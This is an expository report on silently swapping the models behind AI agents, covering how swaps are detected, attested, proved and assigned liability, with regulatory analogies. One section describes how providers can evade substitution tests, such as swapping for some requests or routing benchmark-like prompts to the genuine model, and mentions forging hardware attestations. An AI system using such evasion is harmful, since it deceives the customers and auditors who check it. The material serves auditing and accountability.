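| The agent card | Customers can see the current model before they hire the agent | It doesn't show which model did earlier jobs |
| Each rating | A marketplace can score or discount each model's work separately | The customer has to rely on what the operator tells her |
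| A signed receipt for each job | Someone can later check which model the signer named | A provider or trusted hardware has to issue it |

If an agent's name included the full model version, an operator who changed models every ten weeks would give it about five names a year. Proctor's identifiers avoid most of these name changes by including only the model family, but they don't show upgrades within the family.

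A card is more useful if someone keeps dated copies, because a marketplace could then match each old job to the model listed that day, unless a router had used several models. Mittal proposed a more detailed version of this idea, a capability descriptor that expires.

Ratings can include the model without any effort by customers. The agent's software could send the model's name with the finished work, and the customer's software could copy it into the rating. Chain.Love suggests putting model and version details in the longer file that a rating can link to. This helps a marketplace when the operator is honest, but a dishonest operator can send a false name.

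A receipt is harder to fake if the provider signs it. It could contain the time, the model's name, and fingerprints of the request and the answer. With such receipts, customers could make the daily check that, in the earlier example, cut what the operator gained by a hidden swap from $232.80 to $1.60. But competitors could also learn from the receipts which models the operator uses and how often. A dishonest operator could also collect a receipt from an expensive model, discard its answer and deliver a cheaper model's work. To prevent this, someone would have to match the receipts to the finished return, which is difficult when it took thirty calls to produce.

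For routine bookkeeping, naming the model on the card and in each rating is probably enough, since it takes almost no effort and most mistakes are easy to correct. Receipts are better for tax returns and large payments, if the provider will issue them and the operator accepts the loss of privacy.

### Comparing a service with a reference model

If nobody records a model swap, a tester can look for it in the model's answers. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao and colleagues (2024) treated this as a standard statistical problem. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from the provider's service and from a trusted copy of the model, and tests whether the two sets differ by more than chance.

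Their method needs a function *k* that measures how similar two answers are. If *x* and *x*′ are answers from the trusted copy, and *y* and *y*′ are answers from the service, the gap between the two sources is:

MMD² = E[*k*(*x*, *x*′)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] − 2E[*k*(*x*, *y*)]

MMD stands for "maximum mean discrepancy", and E means the average over many pairs. The gap is zero if answers from different sources are, on average, as similar as answers from the same source.

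Suppose the prompt asks whether a builder's invoice is a repair or an investment, and *k* is 1 when two answers match and 0 when they don't. The trusted copy answers "repair" 90% of the time, and the service 60%. Two answers from the trusted copy match with probability 0.82, two from the service with probability 0.52, and one from each with probability 0.58. The gap is 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58, or 0.18. The tester can check whether chance could explain a gap that large by repeatedly shuffling the answers between the two groups and recalculating the gap.

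Gao and colleagues' best test detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time, using about ten answers per prompt. They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models and found that 11 gave a different distribution of answers from the original models. A provider can cause such a difference by, for example, compressing a model to run faster, so the result doesn't show that the 11 providers were cheating or that their versions were worse.

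A positive result is also less conclusive than it looks when swaps are rare. Suppose 5% of services have secretly changed their model, and a test detects 77% of those but wrongly flags 5% of unchanged services. Fewer than half of the flagged services will have changed their model. A tester who runs this test every week on an unchanged service has about a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. An alarm should therefore lead to a second, stricter test before anyone lowers an agent's score.

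Providers can also try to defeat the test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines several ways to do so, including swapping the model for only some requests, using the right model when a request looks like a benchmark, and revealing less information with each answer. It also tests six ways of detecting substitution, ranging from asking the model what it is to checking the probabilities the model assigned to its words. Asking takes the least effort, but an instruction in the prompt can make a model give any name.

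Swapping the model for only some requests makes a difference in averages much harder to detect. If the service in the invoice example used the other model for only 10% of requests, it would answer "repair" 87% of the time instead of 90%. The gap would fall from 0.18 to 0.0018, and a test based on it would need roughly a hundred times as many answers.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) addresses some of these tricks. Its test ranks the service's answer to each prompt among many answers from a trusted copy of the model, by some score. If the models are the same, the service's answer should be equally likely to land at any rank. With 99 answers from the trusted copy, the service's answer should be in the top ten for about 10% of prompts. If it is there for 25 out of 100 prompts, chance is a very unlikely explanation.

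The paper reports that this test detected differences more reliably than the alternatives it tried, and was harder to defeat by swapping the model for only some requests. It also warns that providers may recognise unusual test questions and send them to the right model. A good test should therefore use prompts that look like ordinary work.

Detection is also difficult because honest providers don't all run the same model in exactly the same way. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that allows for these legitimate differences. The tester uses a local copy of the model to score how likely it was to produce the service's answers. A few answers that the real model would almost never give can reveal a substitution, even one that barely changes the average score.

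The test stayed within its false-alarm limit on all 26 ordinary honest services. When a service substituted another model in 10% of requests, the test detected it after a few hundred requests. This cost a few cents in API charges and took a few minutes of computing. These results are impressive for so little money, but 26 successes are compatible, at 95% confidence, with the test exceeding its false-alarm limit on as many as 11% of honest services. The services covered only two model families.

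All of these tests work best with open models, because the tester needs a trusted copy. Nobody outside OpenAI can run a private copy of GPT-6 Astra for comparison. An operator can instead save the model's answers to a fixed set of prompts and compare them with new answers each week. This can show that something has changed since the first answers were saved, which matters more for detecting a swap than whether the original model was the one advertised. The comparison can't establish the latter.

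The tests also mostly protect operators from providers. An operator can send hundreds of prompts directly to the model, but a shop owner who hires the operator's agent usually can't.

### Running the job again

A validator can check the operator by repeating some of the agent's jobs with the model the operator claims to use, then comparing the results with the agent's. To do this, the validator needs the same instructions, notes and documents the agent had. Under the Ethereum standard, validators could deposit money that they would lose if they reported dishonestly.

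A validator can keep costs down by repeating only a random sample of jobs. Suppose an operator secretly uses a cheaper model for 100 of 1,000 jobs, and the validator repeats a random 5% of the 1,000. The chance that the sample includes none of the 100 is only about 0.6%.

But the validator may not recognise a swapped job even if it is in the sample. A participant in the *ERC-8004* thread objected that the same agent on the same model can give different results on two machines. This is a serious problem for validators, because they have to repeat each job several times to allow for the variation, and even then the original model and its replacement may give the same answer on an easy invoice. An agent's success rate can be steady even when individual answers vary, so the participant's conclusion that ratings would be unreliable is too strong.

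The method also has a cost in privacy, since a validator can't repeat a shop's tax return without seeing its bank statements.

### Trusted hardware

Special hardware can provide direct evidence of what ran. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a computer that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. When the TEE starts, the processor calculates a fingerprint of the software loaded into it, and that software can check the fingerprint of the model's weights. The processor signs the result with a secret key linked to the manufacturer. A customer's software then verifies the signature and compares the fingerprint with the expected one.

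This can work for closed models too, because the provider could keep the weights secret and publish only their fingerprint. Customers wouldn't learn anything about the model from the fingerprint, but they would know the weights had changed if the fingerprint changed.

Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured language models on Nvidia's Hopper chips and found that protected mode slowed typical requests by less than 7%. However, an implementer in the *ERC-8004* thread reported that checking the evidence on a blockchain could exceed the computation limit for one transaction, and recommended checking many attestations together elsewhere.

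Attestation has no statistical error rate, but it depends on the hardware being secure. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, in which someone with physical access to a server uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret signing keys from up-to-date Intel processors and forge attestations. This is a serious weakness here because the company that runs the server may be the one customers want to check.

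Attestation also covers only what runs inside the protected environment. If the bookkeeping operator ran its harness there but rented the model from OpenAI, customers could verify the harness but not the model, unless OpenAI provided its own attestation.

A technique called zkTLS could partly fill the gap. It can prove that data came from a particular website or online service, so an operator could use it to show that a response, including the model's name, came from OpenAI. This could stop the operator from inventing the name in its log, though customers would still have to trust OpenAI to report the right one. A participant in the thread argued that zkTLS is irrelevant to verifying that an agent ran correctly, which is true of the model's calculations because zkTLS doesn't check them.

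### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof can remove the need to trust either the hardware or the provider's word. The provider first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. After each answer, it produces a proof that a model with those weights generated the answer from that input. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights, and the chance that a false proof passes can be made negligible.

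The drawback is that the proof takes a long time to create. In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) proved a full calculation by a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. If the bookkeeping agent made thirty calls per job and each needed a 15-minute proof, a job would take seven and a half hours to prove. Twenty jobs a week would keep the machine busy for 150 of the week's 168 hours. Current commercial agents probably use far larger models. Singh describes such proofs as the strongest form of assurance but currently the most expensive.

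A proof shows only that the committed model gave a particular answer. It doesn't show that the harness used the answer, that the agent's notes were correct, or that the model is good at bookkeeping. An operator who changes models openly can publish a new commitment and go on producing valid proofs while the work gets worse.

### When customers see only the finished work

A shop owner usually receives a set of accounts, not the model's original answers. The harness may have put everything into standard forms, which removes most of the wording that could distinguish one model from another, though she can still count mistakes.

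Suppose the old model made mistakes in 2% of jobs, and the owner decides to complain if she finds mistakes in three or more of forty jobs, which is two weeks of work at twenty jobs a week. If nothing has changed, she has about a 5% chance of complaining wrongly. If a new model makes mistakes in 10% of jobs, she has a 78% chance of noticing in those two weeks. But if the rate rises only from 2% to 3%, she needs about 1,400 jobs, or seventy weeks, to have a similar chance. By then the operator would probably have changed models several more times.

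This assumes that she recognises every mistake promptly, which is unlikely with tax returns. She can find mistakes sooner by including jobs whose correct answers she already knows, of the kind Mittal proposed. An old invoice with a new date and a different supplier's name would be harder for the operator to recognise as a test than a standard benchmark question.

Even when an alarm is correct, the owner learns only that the agent's work has got worse. The cause could be a new model, a change to its instructions or a batch of unusually untidy invoices, and she would need the operator's logs or a signed receipt to find out which.

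## Whether silent model changes undermine attribution and accountability

A shop owner who loses money through her bookkeeping agent can ask the operator to repay it without knowing what went wrong inside the agent. To prevent another loss and decide who ultimately pays for this one, someone has to establish which agent acted, which model made the decision, whether a change of model caused the mistake, and who is responsible. A silent model change can hide which model made the decision and whether the change caused the mistake, but the agent and its operator usually remain identifiable.

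### A wrong payment three days after a change

On Monday, a provider points a model alias to a newer snapshot. The bookkeeping agent's operator uses that alias and doesn't notice the change. On Thursday, the agent receives a $4,800 invoice that seems to come from the builder but gives a new bank account. The agent has a standing rule to ask the owner whenever a supplier's account changes, but it pays without asking, and the money goes to a fraudster.

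With only the agent's identifier, the owner can show that this agent made the payment, and the marketplace can tell her who operates it. That is enough for her to demand a refund and cut off the agent's access to her bank, but it doesn't help the operator find the cause. If an employee happened to edit the agent's notes on Wednesday, the operator may blame the edit, undo it and consider the problem solved. But if the new model pays about six in ten invoices like this one, it will keep doing so after the edit is undone.

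A log of model versions shows that the new snapshot handled the invoice, but a mistake soon after a model change is weak evidence that the change caused it. If the old model made a wrong payment in one job out of 500, then at four jobs a day it had about a 2.4% chance of making at least one in any three days. If 1,000 similar agents use the alias, about 24 of them will make a wrong payment in the three days after the change, even if the new model is no worse. Many of their operators will blame the change.

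A retained copy of the old model allows a fairer comparison. An investigator can give both models exactly what the agent had on Thursday, with the payment tool disconnected, and run each one 100 times. Suppose the new model tries to pay 60 times and the old one 20. With the old model, the agent would have had an 80% chance of not paying, so the change probably caused the loss. If the old model had tried to pay 55 times, it would probably have made the same mistake, and the operator's decision to rely on a written rule for something so important would be a better explanation.

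| Evidence | Which agent acted | Which model decided | Whether the change caused the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Known | Unknown | Unknown |
| Identifier and model version | Known | Known, if the log is honest | Suspected from the timing |
| Identifier, model version and a copy of the old model | Known | Known | Estimated by running both models |

The owner can hold the operator accountable in all three cases, but the comparison improves the operator's chance of choosing the right remedy. Going back to the old model would still let the agent pay one in five such invoices, so the operator should also add code that blocks payments to a changed account until the owner approves them. The comparison also shows whether other operators on the same alias need a warning.

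### Running the old model again

The comparison is easiest while the old snapshot is still available. Requests to a retired Anthropic model fail, according to the company's *Model deprecations*. Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. An investigator could therefore still test a retired Claude model years later, but only with Anthropic's help. A provider that might have to pay for part of the loss has a reason to refuse, so an independent tester should supervise any comparison.

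Even with the same weights, nobody can reproduce Thursday's conditions exactly. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that the software around a model, including its safety filters and the code that selects each word, can change while the model's name stays the same. Providers are also withdrawing settings such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. Google deprecated that setting in July 2026, and Anthropic removed it from the October version of its API. Investigators who can't reduce the randomness have to repeat each run many times.

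### What providers promise about notice

Providers promise to notify operators, mostly about model retirements. A shop owner learns of a change only if her operator tells her.

Some operators will get less notice than the six-month minimum OpenAI sets for generally available models. OpenAI can retire preview models with as little as two weeks' notice. On 14 October 2026, it announced that it would shut down its remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models in the API on 14 January 2027, three months later. Those look like generally available models. The policy allows faster retirement for safety or compliance, but OpenAI gives neither reason in its list.

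ChatGPT users got less time. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026) that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Business customers could keep using it until 3 April in Custom GPTs, which are named assistants with their own instructions. After that, any assistant that had relied on GPT-4o had to run on a different model under the same name.

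Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model. An earlier version of its policy, *Model Deprecations*, generally promised six months. If an agent does twenty jobs a week, 60 days is enough time to compare the old and new models side by side on about 170 live jobs.

An alias, unlike a fixed version, can switch to a new model while keeping the same name. In 2025, Anthropic typically moved its aliases to a new snapshot within a week of releasing it, and it recommended fixed versions for commercial use. Its newer model names, such as claude-opus-5, each refer to a single fixed snapshot, although they look like aliases because they carry no date. Google Cloud offers aliases that move automatically to each new stable version.

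Advance notice of a model change can also mislead operators. In February 2026, Google announced that it would shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 9 March. On that day, requests using the old name began going to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, so an operator who expected error messages would have received answers from another model.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announced a change to GPT-5.2 Instant's style on the day of the change, and the model kept the same name. Same-day notice helps someone who is investigating a mistake, but it comes too late for an operator to test the changed model and prevent one.

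### Who should bear the loss

A fair division depends on who could have prevented the loss.

| How the model changed | Provider | Operator | Shop owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator chose the new model | Pays if it made false claims about the model or hid a known danger | Pays for the rest | Shares the loss only if she contributed to it, for instance by approving a payment she knew was suspect |
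| The provider changed it with notice | Shares the loss if the notice was wrong or too short for testing | Pays for the rest | As above |
| The provider changed it without notice | Pays most of the loss if it changed a fixed version | Pays most of the loss if it chose an alias, and a share if it lacked obvious safeguards | As above |

The operator in the wrong-payment case chose an alias, and so accepted future changes without knowing what they would be. That is careless for an agent that pays bills, at least when a fixed version is available, though it may be fine for one that drafts emails. If the provider had redirected or altered a fixed version without notice, the operator would have a much better case against the provider. The operator would still have to explain why its code let the agent pay an unfamiliar account.

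Notifying the shop owner of a model change shouldn't shift the loss to her. She can't test a model, and she won't know what to check if she learns only that her agent now runs on a different snapshot. The notice helps her only if it also describes what has changed in the agent's work and lets her require approval for every payment until she is satisfied.

In all three situations, the operator should repay the owner first and settle with the provider afterwards, because the owner usually has no contract with the provider and can't see the logs. This also puts the immediate cost on the company that decides which model to use and how much to test it. But the operator may never recover the provider's share, because a contract can limit what the provider owes.

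### What the EU's product liability law covers

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the European Union's 1985 rules on defective products and explicitly treats software as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date changed from 9 December by the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853*.

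The directive takes effect through national laws, which EU countries must pass by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Countries can't make the rules stricter or looser unless the directive allows it. If a country misses the deadline, a claimant there generally can't enforce the directive itself against a private company.

The directive would not cover the mistaken bank transfer. It compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, damage to property (unless the property is used only for work), and loss of data that isn't used for work. The shop owner would have to rely on her contract or on other national law, both of which the directive leaves in place.

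Suppose instead that the new model deletes the owner's family photographs while clearing out duplicate receipts. She could claim compensation for them, but she would have to prove that the agent was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect or the law requires, and that the defect caused her loss. She wouldn't have to prove which model was running. The operator counts as the manufacturer because it sells the agent under its own name.

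The operator might reply that the agent worked when it first went on sale. Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that a defect probably arose later, but this defence fails if the defect came from a software update within their control. Control includes updates that a manufacturer authorises or consents to, even if another company supplies them. An operator that chose an alias has arguably consented to whatever model the provider assigns to it. Courts have yet to decide how far this rule applies when a provider secretly changes a fixed version.

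The provider may be liable too. The directive's definition of a component includes a connected digital service that a product cannot work without, which seems to describe a rented model. If the model was defective and made the agent defective, the owner could claim the full amount from either company, and the company that paid could then seek a contribution from the other. The provider would not be liable if it proved that the agent's design caused the defect, and a comparison of the old and new models would be useful evidence on that point.

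Under the directive, a court can also order the operator to disclose relevant evidence once a claim is plausible, and if the operator refuses, the court presumes that the agent was defective. But this duty covers only evidence that the operator has, so it gives operators little incentive to log model versions. Even without logs, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely, the court must presume the defect unless the operator disproves it.

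An operator who conceals a model change gains little from the deadline for suing, because the owner's three years start only when she knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. A separate limit, normally ten years, applies no matter when she finds out.

Model swaps also matter for agents already on sale. According to Product Law Perspective (2026), older products stay under the previous rules unless a later substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones. A software update can count as such a modification, according to DataGuidance. A modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes an existing one or increases the risk. This test applies unless product-safety law sets its own, as the EU AI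 Act does for some systems.

An operator that planned for model swaps in its first risk assessment could therefore argue that a swap wasn't substantial, even if the new model proved more dangerous. This argument might keep an older agent under the previous rules, but it wouldn't protect an operator whose agent already falls under the new directive. That operator is liable for defective updates within its control, whether or not they are substantial.

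Someone else can also become responsible by changing the model. If a consultant substantially modifies the agent without the operator's consent and then sells the modified version, the consultant counts as its manufacturer. He can avoid liability by proving that the defect was in a part his change didn't affect, such as the link to the bank.

### Incident histories that survive a swap

Compensating a customer after an incident doesn't warn other customers about it. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues proposed identifiers that carry or link to information such as safety certificates and past incidents. They suggest that banks and similar services could require such an ID before an AI system makes a large payment.

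Chan and colleagues propose identifiers with two parts, one for the system and one for the "instance", which is roughly one user's continuing session with it. The system part should change whenever the underlying model does. They tentatively suggest that a session saved and reopened later keep its old ID, or at least link to it, because past incidents may still help explain its behaviour.

Together, these rules suit a long-running agent. If the bookkeeping agent's ID was A:4127 under the old snapshot, it would become B:4127 after the swap, with a link to A:4127. Customers could see that the model had changed and that the agent had operated before the change.

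Chan and colleagues would also let people look up incidents at several levels, such as one instance, one version of a system, or all its versions. The wrong payment would then appear in the agent's own history and in the history of snapshot B, where other operators could find it. This can help establish the cause even without the old model. In the earlier example, about 24 of the 1,000 agents on the alias would have made a wrong payment in three days even without the model change. If 120 did so, the change probably accounts for about 80% of the cases, an estimate no operator could make from one agent's logs. This assumes that operators report cases consistently and that nothing else changed that week.

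*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) applies the idea to agents that create other agents. An ID could link each helper to the agent that started it, and let a service block a harmful helper without blocking the rest. If the bookkeeping agent hands payments to a helper on another model, this link would keep an investigator from examining the wrong model. But attackers could use IDs to target particular agents, or steal an ID and act under someone else's name. Chan and colleagues advise investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive.

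The information attached to an ID can also be out of date. Chan and colleagues noted that by April 2024 OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card, the document that describes the model's abilities and risks. An ID that linked to that card would have named the model correctly but given customers an outdated description of it.

If an agent's history doesn't separate versions, customers can blame a new model for its predecessor's mistakes. Suppose the bookkeeping agent made three wrong payments in 1,000 jobs on snapshot A, and the operator installed snapshot B because of them. A listing that shows only "three wrong payments" would still penalise the operator after the fix. But erasing the errors from the listing would let operators escape a bad history, and customers would lose a useful warning if B performed poorly and the operator went back to A.

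A clean early record doesn't show that B is safer, either. If B has made no wrong payments in its first 50 jobs, its true rate of wrong payments could still be as high as 6%, at 95% confidence, which is twenty times the rate seen with A. The marketplace should therefore keep every incident permanently and show it with the model version and the number of jobs that version had done. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the detail such a history needs. It names Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model and describes how their behavior differed. The operator's own history should include all of its agents' incidents, whichever model was running.

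Some incidents can't be matched to a model version, because the operator kept no log or the provider changed the model without renaming it. If the marketplace left these out, operators would benefit from keeping poor records. It would be better to list them as unresolved under the agent's current model, and move them only when the operator produces evidence that an earlier model was responsible. This is hard on an operator whose provider made an unannounced change to a supposedly fixed version. Such an operator could protect itself by running the same test prompts every week, which would at least show when the behaviour changed.

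## When other fields treat a changed product as a new one

A weekly test can show when an agent's behaviour changed, but someone still has to decide whether the change was big enough to affect the agent's record. Mark Proctor leaves that decision to the operator, who raises a major version number. App stores, safety regulators and chess testers make similar decisions, and several of them don't trust the seller to decide alone.

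### App ratings

Apple used to reset an app's rating with every update. Developers can now choose whether to reset the summary rating when they release a new version, but old written reviews stay on the page, according to Apple's *Ratings, reviews, and responses*. Apple's *Reset an app summary rating* warns that the reset applies in every country and that developers can't undo it after the release. The app's page shows a notice about the reset until enough customers have rated the new version.

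Apple advises developers to reset an app's ratings sparingly. A reset can help when an update fixes what users had complained about, but an app with few ratings may put off new customers.

The weakness of this rule is that it gives the choice to the person with the most to gain. An operator with 980 good results out of 1,000 would keep them after installing a worse model, while an operator with a poor rating would reset it. The notice and the old reviews limit the abuse of resets, but they don't stop an operator from carrying a good record over to a worse model. Apple's automatic reset did prevent that, but it also had the harmful effect on updates that Leyden measured. In the forum thread *App Store Ratings with iOS 11 version*, one developer described holding back a release to keep their app's ratings.

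Google Play never resets an app's rating. Until 2019 it showed the average of all ratings since the app's launch. Google then began giving recent ratings more weight because developers had asked for a rating that reflected the current app, but it didn't reveal the formula, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Google Play ratings system overhauled to account for recent scores*. An app with very few ratings still gets its lifetime average, as Google's *Ratings & Review on the Play Store* explains.

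This reveals a bad update only gradually, as do the windows and decay that some agent systems use. A breakdown of an app's average rating by version would help customers more. Google's *View and analyze your app's ratings and reviews* describes such a breakdown in the console that developers use. A marketplace for agents could publish the same breakdown by model.

Both stores depend on the developer releasing a new version. But an app that gets its answers from a remote server, as most agents do, can change without a new release.

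### Borrowed reviews

Amazon lets sellers combine several products on one page, where they share ratings, reviews and badges such as "#1 Best Seller". The products may differ only in ways that leave the core of the item unchanged, such as colour, size, quantity or flavour.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the vitamin maker Bountiful of abusing this feature in 2020 and 2021. According to its complaint, *In the Matter of The Bountiful Company*, Bountiful had Amazon combine new supplements with established ones that had different formulas. Its new Stress Comfort products then seemed to have about 1,000 ratings and 4.5 stars, when they had only about 26 ratings of their own, averaging 3.2 stars. A manager wrote that people unfortunately did "not love" the products, but that sales had "spiked" as soon as Amazon combined the pages.

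Old ratings would have a similar effect if an agent kept all of them after a model swap. If the displayed score was a simple average, the other 974 ratings averaged about 4.53 stars, so the 26 poor ratings lowered the score by only about 0.03. Even if all 26 had been one-star ratings, the score would have stayed above 4.4.

Another product, Immune 24 Hour+, displayed 11,516 ratings before it was in stock. When Bountiful later had the pages separated, the number of ratings fell from 40,165 to 2,751, and the average fell from what looked like 5 stars to about 4.5. The ratings from other products had therefore inflated this product's average less than Stress Comfort's. Shoppers couldn't tell which average was more inflated, just as an agent's customers can't tell whether an undisclosed model swap has made its work slightly worse or much worse.

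The FTC described this as its first case against "review hijacking". Bountiful paid $600,000 and neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* bars the company from linking products in any way that distorts what consumers think of them, and requires it to save copies of its product pages before and after each change to a link. According to Fox Business' *FTC alleges supplement company 'Hijacked' Amazon reviews to boost sales*, Bountiful said it had used the feature to highlight similar products and hadn't deceived anyone.

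The case concerned different products sold at the same time, and a settlement doesn't establish how a court would treat one product that changes over time. But the reasoning fits some model swaps well. If an operator knows that its new model is worse at tax returns and still advertises the old model's ratings as evidence of how the agent works now, customers see ratings for a better service than the one they will get.

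The FTC also proposed a general ban on reusing reviews for a "substantially different product", meaning one that differed in any material attribute other than colour, size, count or flavour. Some commenters asked how this would apply to an updated version of the same product (FTC, 2024). The agency dropped the ban because it couldn't resolve the objections to the definition on the evidence it had, according to Crowell & Moring's *Final Rule Announced*. It can still bring cases under its general powers against deception, as it did with Bountiful, but the proposal left the question of updated products unanswered.

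### Aircraft that change a little at a time

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. When it tightened its rules, the FAA (2000) explained that manufacturers were producing fewer completely new designs and repeatedly changing approved ones. Small changes had accumulated into significant differences from the original aircraft, according to the FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013).

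US aviation rules classify design changes by their effects. *Changes to Type Certificates*, in the online federal regulations (eCFR), defines a minor change as one with no appreciable effect on weight, strength, reliability or anything else that bears on airworthiness. All other changes are major, except those in separate categories for matters such as noise. For a major change, the manufacturer must show that the changed parts, and whatever they affect, meet the safety requirements.

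If the FAA finds a change to an aircraft significant, the areas it affects must generally meet today's requirements instead of the older ones that applied to the original design, unless this would be impractical or add little safety. A change is automatically significant if the aircraft loses its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind its original approval are no longer valid. Parts that the change doesn't affect can stay under the older requirements.

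Under eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate*, a changed product needs a new certificate if the change is so large that it requires "a substantially complete investigation of compliance". The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee, which advises the FAA, proposed a clearer test in July 2026. Its *Addendum to Final Report* recommends requiring a new certificate when the manufacturer can reuse little or none of its existing evidence. Going from four wing-mounted engines to two would meet that test. Replacing piston engines with turboprops would be a significant change but wouldn't by itself require a new certificate. The FAA may reject these recommendations.

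This is a sensible way to judge a model swap too. By this measure, a swap is a very large change, but it doesn't quite make a new agent, because evidence about the payment limit in the bookkeeping agent's code still applies after the swap.

The FAA's concern about accumulated changes applies even more directly. Suppose a marketplace waives new tests if a model's success rate is within one percentage point of its predecessor's. An agent starts at 98% and loses 0.8 points at each of five swaps. Every swap qualifies for the waiver, but the agent ends at 94%, with three times as many failures as at the start. To account for accumulated changes, the FAA considers a change together with earlier relevant ones, and the committee would judge the largest changes against a fixed "reference type design". A marketplace should likewise compare each new model with the one that produced the agent's record.

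### Changes approved in advance

Medical device makers face a similar problem with software they expect to keep improving. In the United States, they normally need new clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has let them submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. For devices that use AI, the FDA recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks.

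For example, the maker of software that detects strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it for a new type of scanner. The plan would specify the test scans and the minimum accuracy. If the retrained software passes, the maker can release it without another application. The maker would need new authorisation to have the software detect tumours as well, and selling the changed device without that authorisation can be illegal.

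A bookkeeping agent's operator could use the same idea, but it can't describe in October a model that its provider will release in March. The device maker knows what it intends to change because it trains the software itself. The FDA would probably find a plan to install "whatever comes next" too vague, but the operator can still specify the tests that any new model must pass.

The EU's AI Act has a comparable rule for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment (a check that the system meets the Act's requirements) after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that wasn't foreseen or planned in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance, or a change to the purpose the system was assessed for. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the company set out in advance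 don't count.

The company that puts the system on the market under its own name is the first to judge whether a change is substantial, and it carries out many of the assessments itself. The Act calls this company the "provider", but for an agent it would often be the operator. Anyone else who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over those duties. Companies that evade them risk fines.

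An amendment in July 2026 postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts. The EU's product liability law also uses the term "substantial modification", but to decide who pays for harm.

### Chess programs

The volunteers who run the Computer Chess Rating Lists give each version of a chess program its own entry, with its own games and margin of error. A new version of Stockfish, a leading free program, starts without any of its predecessor's results, and the old version stays on the list. A human player, by contrast, keeps one rating for life, however much her style changes.

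Like Apple's old reset, this rule applies even to small improvements, but it does less harm because nobody loses business while a new version waits for its rating, and testers can quickly play the games on their own computers. If 60% of games are draws, a thousand games against equally strong opponents are enough to estimate a program's rating to within about 14 points. A bookkeeping agent's live work produces results far more slowly.

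Testers also run the program themselves, so its author can't easily replace it during the test. An agent's customers lack this protection when the model runs on someone else's computer.

### The rules compared

| Rule | Trigger | Who decides | What carries over | If someone hides the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's rating reset | A new version of the app | The developer | The whole rating or, after a reset, only the written reviews | The old rating stays |
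| Google Play's weighting | New ratings arriving over time | Google's formula | Everything, with recent ratings counting more | New ratings gradually reveal it |
| Amazon's shared listings | A difference beyond details such as colour or size | Amazon, at the seller's request | No reviews, if the products differ substantially | The FTC may bring a case for deception |
| US aircraft rules | A design change, with stricter duties for larger ones | The FAA | Evidence about parts that the change doesn't affect | The aircraft no longer matches its approved design and can't legally fly |
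| FDA change plans | A significant change outside the approved plan | The maker, within limits the FDA has approved | The authorisation, for changes within the plan | Selling the device may be illegal |
| EU AI Act | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new purpose | The system's provider, sometimes with an outside assessor | The old assessment, unless the change is substantial | The company risks a fine |
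| Chess-program lists | A new version | The testers | Nothing, but the old version keeps its entry | Testers hold their own copy, so hiding it is difficult |

### One swap under three rules

Suppose Tally, a bookkeeping agent, moves from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.1 Sol and keeps its instructions, tools and tasks. Its operator planned for such swaps from the start and required a score of at least 95% on a set of stored jobs. Astra scored 98%, and Sol scores 96%. A bookkeeping agent isn't normally high-risk under the AI Act, and aircraft rules don't cover it, but a marketplace could borrow the logic of either rule.

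Under the logic of the AI Act, Tally needs no new assessment, because the operator planned the swap, Sol meets the standard and the purpose is the same. Under the aircraft rules, the assumptions behind Tally's approval included Astra's test results, so the change is significant. The operator must test everything the model affects, but it can reuse the evidence about payment limits. On a chess list, Tally with Sol would be a new entry with no results, listed alongside Tally with Astra, which has a thousand jobs on its record.

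Now suppose that the operator keeps Astra but starts using Tally to run payroll. The answers almost reverse.

| Rule | New model, same work | Same model, new work |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The old assessment stands | New assessment |
| US aircraft rules | New tests of whatever the model affects | New tests of whatever payroll affects |
| Chess-program lists | New entry with no results | Same entry, with all its results |

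The chess list is a poor guide in the payroll case, because a thousand reconciled bank statements are little evidence that Tally can calculate wages. The AI Act's logic doesn't work well for ratings after the swap from Astra to Sol. Sol is good enough to keep working, but it fails twice as often as Astra, and by Reznik's formula Astra's thousand jobs should count as only about 73.

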